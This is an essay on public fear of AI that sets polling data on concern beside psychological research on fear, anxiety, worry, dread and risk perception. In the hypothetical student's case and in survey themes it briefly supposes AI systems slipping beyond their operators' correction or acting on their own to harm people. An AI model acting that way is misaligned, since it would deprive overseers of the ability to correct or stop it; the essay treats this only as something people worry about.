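# Public fear of AI: dread of the unknown, worry about known harms, and how to tell them apart

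## What fear, anxiety, worry and dread mean, and how people feel about AI

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is the unease people report about computer programs that learn to do tasks humans usually do, such as recognising speech, writing and driving. Commentators often attribute it to fear of the unknown, since AI is new and few people understand it. Others say people fear specific things, such as losing their work. Some think films, news reports and AI companies' own warnings have produced the fear, and some think it is a fitting response to a danger nobody can yet describe. Which of these accounts is right depends partly on what people mean when they say AI scares them, because psychologists distinguish several states that this phrase can describe.

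### What the polls report

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew has asked this question six times since 2021 and published all the results in a table alongside the survey (Pew Research Center, 2026).

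| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the total has hardly moved since. The 2021 figure is not perfectly comparable with later ones, because that year Pew described AI to respondents as programs designed to learn human tasks and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". But the different wording does not explain the rise, because Pew notes it only for 2021, and the December 2022 survey gave practically the same result as 2021. Among adults under 30, however, concern kept rising after 2023 and reached 55% in June 2026, the first majority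 in that age group.

Many Americans are also uneasy about how fast AI is developing. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 2026). The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gave a similar figure for "too fast" in February, 63%. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody without an opinion. People who are unsure seem mostly to pick something other than "too fast" when they have to choose, though two surveys eight months apart are not enough to establish that.

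Outside the United States, the longest-running comparison comes from the polling company Ipsos, whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In spring 2025, Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and 52% said that AI products make them nervous, two percentage points more than a year earlier. The set of countries changes over time, so this small rise is weak evidence that nervousness is growing. Optimism also grew in the same survey. People can feel both at once, and more than a third of Pew's respondents say they are equally concerned and excited.

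"Concerned" and "nervous" are the pollsters' words, and neither has a fixed place in the psychology of emotion.

### Fear, anxiety and worry

Definitions usually start from the psychologist David Barlow's distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear is a response to a threat that is present or about to arrive, while anxiety concerns threats that may occur in a future the person cannot foresee. A person is afraid when a dog is running at them, and anxious when walking up the path to a house where there may be a dog. The textbook chapter *Anxiety* quotes Barlow's fuller wording from 2002, in which fear is "a primitive alarm in response to present danger", with strong bodily arousal and an urge to act, and anxiety involves the sense that one cannot predict or control bad events.

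In *Into the unknown*, a review of psychological models of uncertainty, Carleton (2016) concludes from this that people who know enough about a possible threat, or have enough control over it, will not be anxious. They will be calm if there turns out to be no threat and afraid if the threat is coming true. So anxiety, unlike fear, requires a gap in what the person knows. If that is right, polls about AI pick up rather little fear in the strict sense, since most of what respondents expect has not happened to them. An employee who learns on Friday that software will do her job from Monday may well be afraid, but the much larger number of people who think something like that could happen within twenty years are anxious at most.

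*Anxiety* sets Barlow's definition beside a different one from Aaron Beck, Gary Emery and Ruth Greenberg, who took fear to be a judgement that there is "actual or potential danger" in a situation. On their definition, fear is a thought rather than an alarm, so people can fear things that are decades away. Survey respondents also use the word this way. The disagreement is partly about words, because both sides can distinguish immediate danger from distant danger. But Barlow's usage has the advantage of using different words for responses to the two, and with AI the difference between them is large.

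Worry is narrower than either. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* (Stewart, 2021) repeats an early definition by Thomas Borkovec and colleagues: worry is a chain of negative thoughts and images, hard to control, by which a person tries to solve a problem whose outcome is uncertain and may be bad. Later research put more emphasis on words than on images. *Worry* (Borkovec, Ray and Stöber, 1998) describes people who worry as mostly talking to themselves about what might go wrong. When experimenters asked volunteers to worry about a current concern, verbal thoughts came to outnumber images, both in patients with an anxiety disorder and in people without one. Both groups gave their highest ratings to the same two reasons for worrying: it helps them find ways to avoid a bad event, and it prepares them for the worst if they cannot.

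Stewart describes anxiety as a combination of this kind of thinking and bodily symptoms such as a fast heartbeat and sweating. Borkovec and colleagues report an experiment in which people who were afraid of public speaking pictured a frightening scene. Those who worried just beforehand showed no heart-rate response to the scene, whereas those who had been thinking neutral or relaxing thoughts did. A person can therefore worry a lot about AI and have few physical symptoms.

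In an interview about global warming in Science Connected Magazine's *Climate Change* (2016), the psychologist Sander van der Linden called worry an active state that often moves people to deal with a threat, and said that fear more often overwhelms them and leads to inaction or denial. Experiments on worry, however, do not support treating worry about AI as the specific, sensible response and dread as the vague one. In studies by Joachim Stöber, participants chose some topics they worried about and some they did not, then listed the risks and bad consequences of each. Independent judges rated the answers about worry topics as less concrete, and the more someone worried about a topic, the vaguer the answers were. Borkovec and colleagues have in mind thoughts like "something awful will happen", and *A cognitive model of pathological worry* gives a similar example, "what if the worst happens?"

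Worrying also doesn't reliably solve the problem a person is worried about. In Borkovec's early experiment, *Preliminary exploration of worry* (1983), 15 minutes of worry left people with more intrusive negative thoughts during the next task, whether or not they were habitual worriers. Stewart reconciles such results with van der Linden's more favourable view by arguing that moderate worry directs attention to a problem and helps a person adapt, while excessive worry gets in the way of solving it. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't contradict Stöber's result. Worrying is an activity, and someone may do it for hours without being able to state a specific bad outcome, a *named harm*.

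### Dread and the unknown

Carleton treats fear as a scale that runs from "dislike" or "bother" to "terror" or "dread". A person with a dog phobia may feel a little fear at the thought of a dog, more on meeting a young pug, and paralysing terror on meeting a Rottweiler, though less if the Rottweiler is asleep in a cage that looks secure. Dread in this sense means only strong fear, so a person can dread something definite, such as a planned operation.

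When commentators talk about dread of AI, they usually also mean that the person cannot say what is going to happen. *Diffuse dread* is strong apprehension about AI in someone who cannot say what harm they expect. This excludes a man who feels slightly uneasy about chatbots and cannot say why, because his apprehension is mild, and a woman who lies awake over a fake video of her daughter, because she can name the harm.

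Carleton defines an unknown as "the perceived absence of information at any level of consciousness". An unknown in this sense depends on the person's awareness rather than on the world. He gives the example of a skydiver who takes gravity as known and predicts what will happen on that basis. She revises her prediction when she notices that she knows nothing about the quality of her parachute, even though the parachute itself hasn't changed.

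Carleton argues that people can fear the unknown, even though fear concerns present threats, because they notice the missing information now. Its absence can itself seem dangerous and immediate, which is fear, while they also expect it to last and lead to something bad, which is anxiety. Some people find this much harder to bear than others do, a lasting trait that psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty.

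The definition says nothing, though, about what sort of information is missing, and with AI at least three things can be.

- **Unknown odds.** People can describe the outcome but cannot say how likely it is. The jumper knows what a failed parachute would mean and has no idea how often this model fails.
- **Unimagined outcomes.** Something may happen that nobody has thought of. No example is possible, since an outcome stops being unimagined once somebody describes it.
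- **Facts that specialists have.** The person who packed the parachute knows what state it is in, and the jumper does not. In the same way an engineer at an AI company may know how long the company keeps a customer's conversations, while the customer can only guess.

Carleton's definition fits these unevenly. People easily notice that they lack a probability, but they may not notice that they lack a fact specialists have. Someone who is confidently wrong about how a chatbot works is ignorant, but has no unknown in Carleton's sense and so nothing of that kind to fear. Nobody can notice that a particular unimagined outcome is missing, so people can only suspect that there are outcomes they haven't heard of.

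The claim that people fear AI because it is unknown can mean several things. People may lack facts that specialists have, which someone could in principle supply. They may fear outcomes whose odds are uncertain, and better evidence and forecasting might narrow those odds. Or they may fear outcomes that nobody has imagined. Experts can offer no more help with these than anyone else, except perhaps a better sense of how often lists of possible outcomes have proved incomplete. A critic who says that the public fears the unknown and therefore needs educating assumes the first meaning without arguing for it.

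### Three people who say that AI scares them

Suppose that a translator, a retired nurse and a student all say "AI scares me".

The translator expects to lose her job. She can name the harm and what would follow from it, such as a smaller flat, but she doesn't know how likely it is or when it would happen. While the agency still sends her work, she is anxious rather than afraid. She worries in the strict sense when she lies awake considering whether to retrain, specialise in legal texts or cut her rates. If the agency tells her it will stop using human translators next month, most of the unknowns disappear. On Carleton's reasoning, her anxiety should then give way to fear, so having more information would make her feel worse, or at least different.

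The retired nurse feels strongly that it is all going somewhere bad, but she cannot name a harm. This is diffuse dread, and of the three she comes closest to what people mean by fear of the unknown. One survey answer is not enough to tell why she names no harm. She may sense that specialists know things she does not, she may believe that nobody knows what is coming, specialists included, or she may fear a definite harm that she has not put into words. Borkovec and colleagues note that people are mostly aware of their surface fears and seldom reach the catastrophe underneath, which is why therapists repeatedly ask patients what would be so bad about the thing they fear. An interviewer who asked the nurse three more questions might learn that she is worried about a grandson who talks to a chatbot more than to his parents.

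The student has read about loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will come to act in ways that the people responsible for them can no longer correct or stop. His case is the hardest to classify because he can name the harm, so he does not have diffuse dread, but he can describe it only in outline. He does not know the odds and has seen that specialists disagree about them. When somebody asks how exactly it would happen, he may say that a system cleverer than its operators would find a way they had not thought of, so the harm he names includes an outcome he has not imagined. His emotional state is also the hardest to guess. He may lie awake, or he may hold his view only as an opinion, as people can believe that a large earthquake is due without feeling anything about it on most days.

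Real people combine these cases. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press's October report, said his first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and described a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He then brought up the film *The Terminator*, said "I don't know where it's going to land", and added that he could do nothing to control it. His answer moved from a named harm to open-ended uncertainty and then to the helplessness that Barlow counts as part of anxiety. He also pictured the trucks vividly, whereas laboratory studies associate worry with wordy, abstract thinking. Classifying him as either worried or full of dread would leave out part of his answer.

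### Why "concerned" does not tell them apart

If Pew had surveyed all three in June, the translator and the nurse would presumably both have answered "more concerned than excited", and the results would not have distinguished between them. The student might have answered differently, because Pew asked about the use of AI in *daily life* and he may enjoy using it for his coursework every day. He could truthfully have chosen "equally concerned and excited", which would have put him in a milder category than the other two even though he expects the worst outcome.

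Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement. Someone with faint misgivings and no enthusiasm counts as more concerned than excited, while someone who is both terrified and thrilled does not. The 52% therefore shows how many people lean towards concern, but not how strongly they feel it. The question also had no "not sure" option. Pew offered three answers, and about 1% of respondents gave none of them. In the same survey, Pew asked whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs over the next twenty years and included "not sure" as an option, which 14% chose.

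"Concern" is also a weak word. Stewart built his questionnaire around personal worry because, according to earlier research he quotes, it is an active emotional state closely linked to what people do about a threat, whereas people can express broad concern "without any particular motivational or emotional content". A respondent may call AI concerning, as they might the national debt, without feeling worried about it. Kelly Opp, another person the Associated Press interviewed, readily listed overuse, fewer personal connections and laziness as harms, but she seems not to worry much. She also called AI wonderful for some purposes and said the speed of its development does not really bother her.

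Those who report the results use the words interchangeably. Pew titled its chart of the June figures "Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb", though the question was about concern. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* presents a rise in worry as a rise in concern. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years before.

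Asking about specific harms helps up to a point. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked separately, in a September 2026 poll, about AI models acting on their own to harm people and about people using the models to harm others. Most Americans worried about the first and even more about the second. Questions like these might separate the student from the translator. They are less useful for the nurse, who could not name a harm herself. She could say she worries about both even if she had neither in mind before the interviewer named them.

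The wording of a poll question may affect whether worry about AI appears to be rising or falling. Fox found more voters worried than two years earlier, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of people who say AI makes them *feel* worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Different samples and dates may explain some of this, but the results don't necessarily conflict. "Worried about AI" can express a judgement on a public issue, and that judgement may well harden even as the feeling fades because people get used to the programs.

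## The view that people fear AI because it is unknown

Most people do not know how a refrigerator works, and this does not frighten them. Anyone who attributes unease about AI to fear of the unknown therefore has to explain why missing information is frightening in this case when it usually is not.

### Fear of the unknown as the basic fear

Carleton deals with cases like the refrigerator by counting only missing information that matters to the person or that she needs for a judgement she is trying to make. Such a gap makes it harder to predict what will happen, and so harder to control it. Predicting an event means having some idea of whether, when and where it will happen, and how severe it will be. To feel in control of it, a person must be reasonably sure that something she can do would make it less bad. Carleton, drawing on the psychologist Albert Bandura, says this requires her to believe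 both that a certain action would bring about that result and that she is able to carry it out.

The translator who expects to lose her job can neither predict nor control what will happen to her. If she switches to legal texts, she cannot tell whether that work will last longer than other translation work, or whether she would be good enough at it.

People who notice such gaps try to regain prediction and control. Carleton's skydiver can take a second parachute, look up how often parachutes fail, or stay in the plane. Someone uneasy about AI can do rough equivalents of the first two by saving money or reading about the technology. But she can't avoid AI the way the skydiver can avoid jumping, because her employer and her bank may use a chatbot even if she refuses to. This is probably the best reason to think that AI is especially likely to cause this kind of fear.

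Carleton also allows that people can be curious about an unknown when enough of the situation is predictable and they feel able to cope. That would help explain why so many of Pew's respondents are equally concerned and excited. People risk little by asking a chatbot for a recipe, even if they don't know what it will produce, but they can't briefly try out a changed labour market and then go back to the old one.

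*The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (Anderson, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) observes that people usually dislike uncertainty and will pay to reduce it, yet they read mystery novels, gamble and watch sport, and enjoy a film less once somebody has told them the ending. The paper suggests mental simulation as the explanation. People who do not know what will happen imagine what might, and they tend to imagine bad outcomes. This explanation changes the view, even though Carleton is one of its proponents. If people must picture something bad before they are frightened, they are at least partly afraid of the harm they picture, and fear of the unknown begins to look like worry about harms they could name if asked.

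Carleton's more ambitious claim depends on the missing information being unpleasant in itself. In *Fear of the unknown* (2016), he argues that it "may be a, or possibly the, fundamental fear" underlying anxiety. A fundamental fear explains more specific fears, such as those of dogs or flying, and is not explained by another fear. Carleton revised earlier researchers' criteria for identifying such fears and applied them to several candidates. According to *A preliminary comparison of fundamental fears related to anxiety* (Papenfuss and Ostafin, 2021), he narrowed the list to death, pain and the unknown. He then preferred the unknown because it alone is both inherently aversive (people find it unpleasant without having to learn that it leads to something else) and logically irreducible (it does not break down into simpler fears).

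Fear of death may not be fundamental, because it seems to consist of other fears, such as fear of a painful end, of what comes afterwards, or of what will become of one's children. Fear of pain is harder to explain as fear of the unknown. A man about to have a wound stitched without anaesthetic may know exactly how much it will hurt and for how long, and still be afraid. Carleton could fairly answer that the man fears something imminent, while his own claim is about what underlies anxiety. But this answer makes the claim less surprising, because anxiety, as Barlow defines it, already concerns a future that the person cannot foresee.

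Papenfuss and Ostafin tested the claim by measuring all three fears in 373 people and using them together to predict how anxious each person was. This kind of analysis shows how much each fear adds to the prediction beyond the other two. Fear of the unknown was the strongest predictor, and fear of pain made a smaller separate contribution. This supports Carleton as far as one survey at a single point in time can. However, the definitional problem applies here too. If anxiety partly consists of discomfort about an unpredictable future, a questionnaire about fear of the unknown has an advantage over one about pain because it partly measures anxiety itself. Papenfuss and Ostafin call for clearer concepts and a wider range of measures. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety*, a review of research on intolerance of uncertainty, nonetheless describes fear of the unknown as the basic process beneath all anxiety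 disorders, a much stronger claim than Carleton's "may be".

Even if Carleton is right about what all anxiety has in common, that doesn't show that people fear AI because it is unknown. A theory of all anxiety cannot explain why AI makes people more uneasy than a new food preservative does.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

Risk perception researchers study that question by comparing hazards. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues published the founding study in 1978, seeking to explain why people's sense of danger often bears little relation to the number of deaths. Cars kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. According to Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), such research is meant to help health and safety regulators anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

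The method is known as the psychometric paradigm. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study almost unchanged, so their version shows how it works. They gave participants the original list of 30 activities and technologies, which runs from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

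- how voluntarily people take the risk;
- how soon the harm follows;
- how precisely the people exposed to the risk know it;
- how precisely science knows it;
- how far a person can avoid harm by skill or care;
- how new the risk is;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once;
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction";
- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal.

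Averaging over the participants gives each hazard nine scores, and many of these scores are correlated. For example, most hazards rated as new are also rated as having poorly known risks. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that uses such correlations to replace the original scales with fewer underlying dimensions. Two dimensions were enough to summarize the ratings in 1978 and again in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, where they captured 84% of the variation.

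Slovic and his colleagues named the two dimensions unknown risk and dread risk. In the newer data, a hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, if its effects are delayed, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed know it well. It scores high on dread risk if people consider it catastrophic and uncontrollable and react to it with gut-level dread. The two scores give a hazard's position on a map. In 1978 nuclear power scored very high on both.

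AI was not on the 1978 list, and Fox-Glassman and Weber kept that list unchanged, so neither study shows whether AI belongs in the same corner. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) applied a psychometric approach to AI in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, with 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts. Each respondent judged how likely, risky, useful and desirable they found 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI that "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgments, and about a third as much in the experts'.

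Brauner and colleagues' maps, however, show ratings such as risk and benefit, but not dread or how well people think the risk is understood. We therefore can't use them to check whether the scenarios that seemed riskiest were also the ones people understood least. The range of scenarios also suggests that a single position for "AI" would mean little, since the loss of office jobs and a machine that treats humans as a threat would probably be far apart.

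### Whether people dread what they do not understand

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that hazards that score high on unknown risk seem less dangerous to people. This contradicts the claim in popular accounts of risk perception, such as Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, that the harder a risk is to understand, the more afraid of it people are likely to be.

Besides rating hazards on the nine scales, 33 of Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants judged the risk of dying from each one. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a hazard twice as risky got a 20. Perceived risk rose by 4.4 points for each step up in dread risk and fell by 4.5 points for each step up in unknown risk. Both results were statistically significant, and together the two dimensions accounted for about 60% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards. A few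 of the ratings show where these results come from. On the two knowledge scales, 1 means that the risk is known precisely and 7 means that it is not known.

| Hazard | Unknown to those exposed | Unknown to science | Gut-level dread | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 1.78 | 1.97 | 4.36 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 3.59 | 2.47 | 5.28 | 64 |
| Smoking | 1.79 | 1.86 | 2.69 | 56 |
| Vaccinations | 4.27 | 2.68 | 2.57 | 20 |
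| Food colouring | 5.04 | 3.23 | 2.06 | 17 |

People think those who eat food colouring know very little about its risks, yet they rate only a handful of hazards as less dreaded. They dread handguns even though everyone knows what a handgun does.

A defender of the view could object that judging a hazard deadly is not the same as fearing it. Someone may think smoking is deadly and feel nothing at the sight of a cigarette. Ratings of gut-level dread are closer to fear, but they don't support the view either. Across the 30 hazards, dread correlated at −0.19 with being unknown to the people exposed and at −0.27 with being unknown to science. The view predicts positive correlations, and with so few hazards, neither figure differs reliably from zero. Dread correlated much more strongly with control, at −0.70, meaning that people tended to feel more dread of hazards they thought no skill or care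 could protect them from.

*Understanding animal fears* similarly reports that people's fear of an animal was closely related to how unpredictable, uncontrollable, dangerous and disgusting they found it, but unrelated to how familiar they were with it. So the later steps in Carleton's reasoning, from lost prediction and control to fear, have better support than the idea that missing information is frightening in itself. Most people are apparently calm about not knowing what is in their food, but they might well worry more if they also believed that they could neither avoid it nor do anything about the consequences.

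A technology can evidently become much better known and still be dreaded, as nuclear power has. By 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their data, it had dropped to tenth place out of 30 on unknown risk, but it still had the highest rating for gut-level dread. The 1978 and 2013 groups of participants were too small and too different for an exact comparison (the 1978 group consisted of members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands).

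One result in the replication does support the view. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales together to predict perceived risk, newer hazards came out as riskier than older ones with otherwise similar ratings. This is weak evidence, because it is hard to separate the effects of nine closely related scales with only 30 hazards. In the same analysis, hazards that people can control more easily also came out as riskier, which is hard to believe. In the 1978 study, newness on its own had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.05).

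A more serious limitation is that the 75 participants thought scientists understood every risk on the list fairly well. No hazard scored above 3.23 for being unknown to science, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. The participants' answers therefore cannot show how people respond to a technology that they believe scientists do not understand.

The two-dimensional map may also be unstable. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined the same nine qualities in Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension, separate from both dread and the unknown. In such cases, people can feel that a danger is beyond their control whether or not they find it mysterious or expect a catastrophe. Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control where AI was going, may have been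 describing this feeling.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg rejects much more of the paradigm. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that novelty has little effect on how people perceive risk, and that researchers have measured dread badly and overrated its influence. He discounts the many replications because, in his view, nearly all of them use the same misleading method. By this argument, Fox-Glassman and Weber's study adds little, because it copied the original as closely as possible.

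Sjöberg also says that the paradigm leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, which seems to conflict with the figure of 60%. This may be partly because Fox-Glassman and Weber worked with averages, which remove the differences between people and make the remaining variation much easier to explain. They acknowledge this drawback. Their defence would be that averages suit their question of why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles. I think that defence works for comparisons between hazards, but it doesn't help explain the AI polls, where the question is why one person is concerned and another is not.

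Sjöberg also reports that experts see as much risk as the public does, except when they are responsible for managing that risk, in which case they judge it to be drastically smaller. If he is right, specialists may be calm about a technology more because of their position than because of their knowledge. The experts Brauner and colleagues surveyed knew more about AI than the public and also worked in the field, so either difference could explain their lower estimates of risk.

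### People who find uncertainty hard to bear

If people fear AI because they lack information about it, those who cope badly with missing information should fear it more than others do. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant data from 1,849 young Arabic speakers in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. Participants said how afraid they were of four things, including "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". They also completed a standard 12-item questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty, with statements such as "I find it stressful not knowing what will happen in the future."

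The questionnaire's two parts measure prospective anxiety, the tendency to look ahead and prepare for possible dangers, and inhibitory anxiety, the tendency to freeze or hold back when a situation is unclear. Fear of AI and robots correlated with prospective anxiety at 0.24 and with inhibitory anxiety at 0.20. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that fear has in common with each part, about 6% and 4%. These shares overlap because the two parts correlate with each other at 0.62, so together they account for a little over 6% of the differences in fear.

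Imperfect questionnaires make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction, based on the reliabilities Kerbage and colleagues report, raises the figure for prospective anxiety from 6% to about 9%. Other causes still account for more than nine-tenths of the differences between people.

Kerbage and colleagues also asked whether participants thought their lives depended on their own efforts or on fate and other people. Those who attributed more to fate and other people were slightly more afraid of AI, as one would expect if a lack of control is frightening, but the correlation was only 0.11. Answers to the two questions used to measure this belief agreed so poorly with each other that the result is weak evidence either way.

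The sample limits what the study can show. Participants passed the survey link on to people they knew, their average age was 21, and about three-quarters were women. Each person answered only once, so the data cannot show whether intolerance of uncertainty leads to fear of AI, the reverse, or whether a general tendency to be anxious causes both. The study appeared in August 2026, but the answers date from July 2023, when chatbots were much newer to most people.

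A small correlation is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because correlations concern differences between people. Fog makes all drivers slow down, even though how nervous each of them is may explain very little about who drives at 40 and who at 50. Similarly, the unknown could make nearly everybody somewhat uneasy about AI, including people who normally tolerate uncertainty well. The study does count against the suggestion that those who fear AI are mainly people who cannot stand uncertainty.

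If people fear AI mainly because it is unfamiliar, their concern should fall as they get used to it. Pew's polls offer a rough test. Concern jumped after the release of ChatGPT, when many people first met a program whose answers they could not predict, and it has not fallen back although chatbots have become far more familiar. A defender of this view can reply that AI kept changing, so new unknowns replaced the old ones, and the polls cannot rule this out.

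### Unknown to one person, or to everyone

That reply depends on whose ignorance it means. One person may not understand AI but assume that the engineers who build it do, while another thinks the engineers don't understand it either. Nieman Reports lists these as separate reasons for fear: some risks are hard to understand, and for others there are not enough answers. It attributes the widespread fear of new technologies to the lack of answers.

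The man and his neighbour would probably respond differently to an expert. If the expert explains how a chatbot works and what its makers have done to keep it safe, the man may feel better, though whether knowledge calms people is a separate question. The neighbour will want to know what the makers cannot predict. If the expert admits that there is a great deal they cannot predict, the neighbour will be no calmer, and the man may start to share her fear. Her fear may simply be the ordinary preference for known odds over unknown ones.

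The psychometric studies ask about the two kinds of ignorance separately, but the answers are closely correlated. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the ratings for "unknown to those exposed" and "unknown to science" correlated at 0.85 across the 30 hazards, and in *Public health crisis as a stress test* both consistently belonged to the same dimension. Vaccinations show that the two can differ. Participants thought that science knew the risks fairly well (2.68) and that the people being vaccinated knew much less (4.27), which is the man's situation. If people rated AI well above the midpoint for being unknown to science, it would differ from every hazard on the 1978 list, and the finding that poorly known hazards seem less risky might not apply to it.

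The questionnaire that Kerbage and colleagues used also does not separate the two neighbours, since both might find it stressful not to know what will happen. To tell them apart, an interviewer would have to ask each of them how well they understand what AI might do, and then how well they think the people who build it understand that.

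## The view that people are worried about harms they can name

An interviewer can also simply ask people why AI scares them. Those who doubt that people fear the unknown expect most of them to have an answer. On this view, "AI scares me" is shorthand for a specific worry, such as that software will take the speaker's job or that a scammer will copy her voice and call her mother for money. The translator fits this view well because she worries about losing her income. If somebody guaranteed her that income for life, most of her anxiety would presumably go away, even though she would know no more about AI than before.

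People who hold this view often add that these expectations of harm are reasonable. That claim needs separate evidence, since a person can have a specific harm in mind and be wrong about it.

### Reasons in people's own words

A list of harms can suggest worries that people didn't already have, so the best evidence comes from questions they answer in their own words. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025), Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked this group for their main reason and sorted the answers into themes. The right-hand column below shows the four most common themes as shares of all adults. For example, 17% of the group cited loss of control, which is about 10% of all adults.

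| Main reason for rating the risks high | Of those who rate them high | Of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| AI makes accurate information harder to find or recognise | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for crime and other bad purposes | 11% | 6% |

Far more than 10% of adults may worry about control, because Pew asked only for the main reason and did not ask people who rated the risks as medium to explain their rating. The answers show how specific people's worries can be. A schoolteacher wrote that children would lose curiosity and the ability to solve problems if they handed the struggle of learning over to a machine. A man in his forties wrote that criminals could fake a person's voice or face, steal identities and frame innocent people. Programs can already write a pupil's essay and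 imitate a voice, so neither of them has to guess how the technology will develop.

The most common reason, that AI will make everyone lazier, also does not fit the usual picture of a frightened public. People who give this reason expect a slow loss, and may well feel more regret than alarm. Similarly, in Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a poll from mid-2025, two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. When they explained in their own words why it was unsafe, one of the main reasons was inaccurate output, which is much milder than other harms the word "unsafe" could cover.

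Pew's four themes add up to 73%. If each answer counted towards only one theme, about a quarter of those who rate the risks high gave some other reason or none. Some of them surely had a definite harm in mind, such as unemployment, which isn't one of the four themes. Others may have written that they just have a bad feeling about AI. Even if the whole group were that vague, and so were all the answers about control, people who see high risks but can't name any would make up 44% of those who rate the risks high, or a quarter of all adults. The real share is probably much smaller.

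### What users of one chatbot object to

The largest collection of such answers comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had done so, in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, everyone answered the same set of questions, along with follow-up questions adapted to their answers. The questions covered first what people hoped for from AI, and later whether AI could develop in any way that would go against those hopes or their values. Anthropic also used Claude to sort the answers, and one interview could count towards several concerns.

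| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliable output | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Decline of people's own thinking | 16.3% |
| Lack of laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Loss of meaning and creative work | 11.7% |
| Too many restrictions on AI | 11.7% |
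| Loneliness and dependence on AI | 11.2% |
| AI that flatters its users or agrees too readily | 10.8% |
| Existential risk, including uncontrollable AI | 6.7% |

People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% had none. Anthropic observes that most hopes reflected a few basic wishes, such as having more time, while concerns were more varied and more concrete.

Anthropic also counted how many people spoke from experience, which helps in judging how well founded the concerns are. This count covers everyone who discussed a harm in any part of the interview, so the totals differ somewhat from those in the table. Experience includes what people saw happen to others but not what they read in the news. Of the 37% who brought up unreliable answers, about four in five had come across them directly. Of the 17% who brought up the decline of people's thinking, just under half had seen it, and educators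 were at least two and a half times as likely as the average respondent to have done so, presumably in their students. Economic displacement came up in 18% of the interviews, but only 4% of respondents had seen it, while 14% expected it. Those who had seen it included an American technical support worker who lost a job because the employer wanted to replace staff with AI. People therefore have the most direct evidence for the mildest of these harms. Their expectations about jobs may still prove right, but they rest mainly on inference.

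The interviews have serious limits as a measure of public fear. The respondents were active Claude users, two-thirds of whom viewed AI positively, so the sample missed anyone who avoids chatbots out of fear. Respondents talked about their hopes first, which may have kept their attention on AI's benefits. Anthropic also left out people who did not answer the question about concerns, which would tend to remove someone like the retired nurse, who feels dread but has nothing definite to report. Several of the concerns are hardly fears. People who find Claude too restricted want more from it, and many who mention wrong answers sound like dissatisfied customers. The interviews show in some detail what people who know AI well dislike about it, but not how many people are afraid without being able to say why.

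A second survey covers part of this gap. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov poll 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, both users and non-users of AI, in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (people no longer being able to think for themselves) 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority, even though Anthropic counted everyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest of five answers.

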